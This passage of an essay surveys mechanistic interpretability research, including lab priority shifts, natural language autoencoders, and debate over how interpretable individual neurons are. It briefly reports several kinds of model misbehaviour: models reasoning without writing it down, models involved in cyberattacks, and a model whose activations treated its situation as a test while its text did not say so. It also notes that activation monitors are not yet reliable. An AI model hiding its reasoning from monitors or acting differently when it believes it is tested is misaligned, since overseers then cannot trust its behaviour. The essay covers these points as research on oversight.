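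How deeply a person needs to understand a network depends on what they want to do. If an applicant finds that changing only their recorded sex reverses the network's decision, that single pair of inputs is a strong basis for a complaint, regardless of how the network treats other inputs. An engineer can also find a fault from one case, such as a small Qwen3 model giving the word "commas" no weight against writing a comma. But one case doesn't show how common the fault is or where in the network it arises.

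Choosing an action takes more than a contrastive explanation of one prediction. An applicant who plans to work longer hours needs to know that the approval holds over a range of hours, because under some models, working even longer would lead to another refusal. Someone who has to certify that a network will never produce a certain output needs to know how it responds to every possible input, which a sample of contrasts can't show. A mechanistic explanation could help, but only if it includes everything that could produce that output.

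Mechanisms are thus needed for particular purposes rather than for explanation in general. Räz also notes that people with no interest in a model's inner workings may still need explanations that draw on them. A loan applicant may only want to know why the bank refused, but the most accurate answer might come from someone who has examined the model's layers.

### Complete mechanistic explanation in 2026

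Interpretability teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Smith and colleagues (2025) describe the Google DeepMind team's shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear more directly on making advanced AI go well. Lindsey (2026) reports a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The Anthropic team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components and describing how these interact. A complete account proved difficult, and the team now prioritizes work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

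Lindsey's other reasons concern urgency more than whether full understanding is possible. Newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people learn less from reading their text. Models have also behaved badly in real incidents, including cyberattacks on people and systems, and the team investigates which factors led to such actions. These investigations concern single events, and they often have an obvious foil, which is what the developers expected the model to do. A team that set out to explain whole models therefore now works partly on local questions, though it answers them with evidence from inside the network.

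One newer interpretability tool translates activations into text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) motivates it by arguing that sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves" because their output is still complex. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe a list of activations in words and another copy to reconstruct the activations from the description. The smaller the reconstruction error, the more information the description must contain. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test, although its text didn't mention this.

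The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked these cases with independent methods. Even an accurate description covers only what a representation contains at one point in the network, not how earlier layers computed it or whether later layers use it, so it does not yet provide mechanism-level understanding. Lindsey says that Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but that they are not reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

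The fuller aim also has defenders. Cammarata, who had studied the curve detectors, now works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability products. In October 2026, his *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that the outlook for explaining networks in detail may be far better than he had feared. Researchers had long known of neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated features into the same neurons. If that explanation is right, researchers have to separate the features with a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, before they can study them.

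Cammarata now believes that he and others misread the early evidence. The neuron for cats and cars, for example, responds to a V shape that both have. Other neurons start with one pattern and extend to related ones, like a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself". In the original InceptionV1, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. When he retrained the network with the same size and training data but a more modern design, 99% to 100% of them were. For the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the figures depend on what counts as a single job.

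Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, followed up with measurements on a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92.2% of certain neuron activations at each step raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, so most of the computation seems to depend on a small number of strong activations. The researchers then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied, and tested the descriptions:

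| Test of a neuron's description | Result |
|---|---|
| **Telling text that activates the neuron from random text** | 95% correct |
| **Replacing the neuron's strong activations with predicted ones** | 73% of the restorable damage from removing the neuron repaired |
| **Writing new text to activate the neuron** | Stronger activation than anywhere in 10 billion tokens of text |

The first result is weaker evidence than the second because random text is an easy comparison. A description such as "Colorado" would pass even if the neuron also responded to every other western state. The second result measures how well the description can substitute for the neuron. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons respond to unrelated things. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

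*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports several objections to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, though in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* he argues against dismissing the field outright. Neel Nanda finds the work interesting but doesn't think it changes the big picture much. Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings.

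Hilton's figure and an estimate that 90% of neurons have one main job could both be roughly right, though they seem to conflict. Knowing when each neuron is active doesn't show how thousands of neurons together produce an answer. Cammarata acknowledges that researchers don't yet know how much combinations of neurons matter. CarolusRenniusVitellius argues that it is also unclear what makes a set of parts a circuit, and suggests looking for parts that training tends to preserve or eliminate together.

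Recomposition, which would replace all the neurons with descriptions at once, would test more directly how complete an explanation is. The second test above replaces only one neuron and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. Replacing them all would be much harder because small errors in early layers would affect every later layer. Without its correction terms, the transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues put in place of every MLP matched the original model only half the time.
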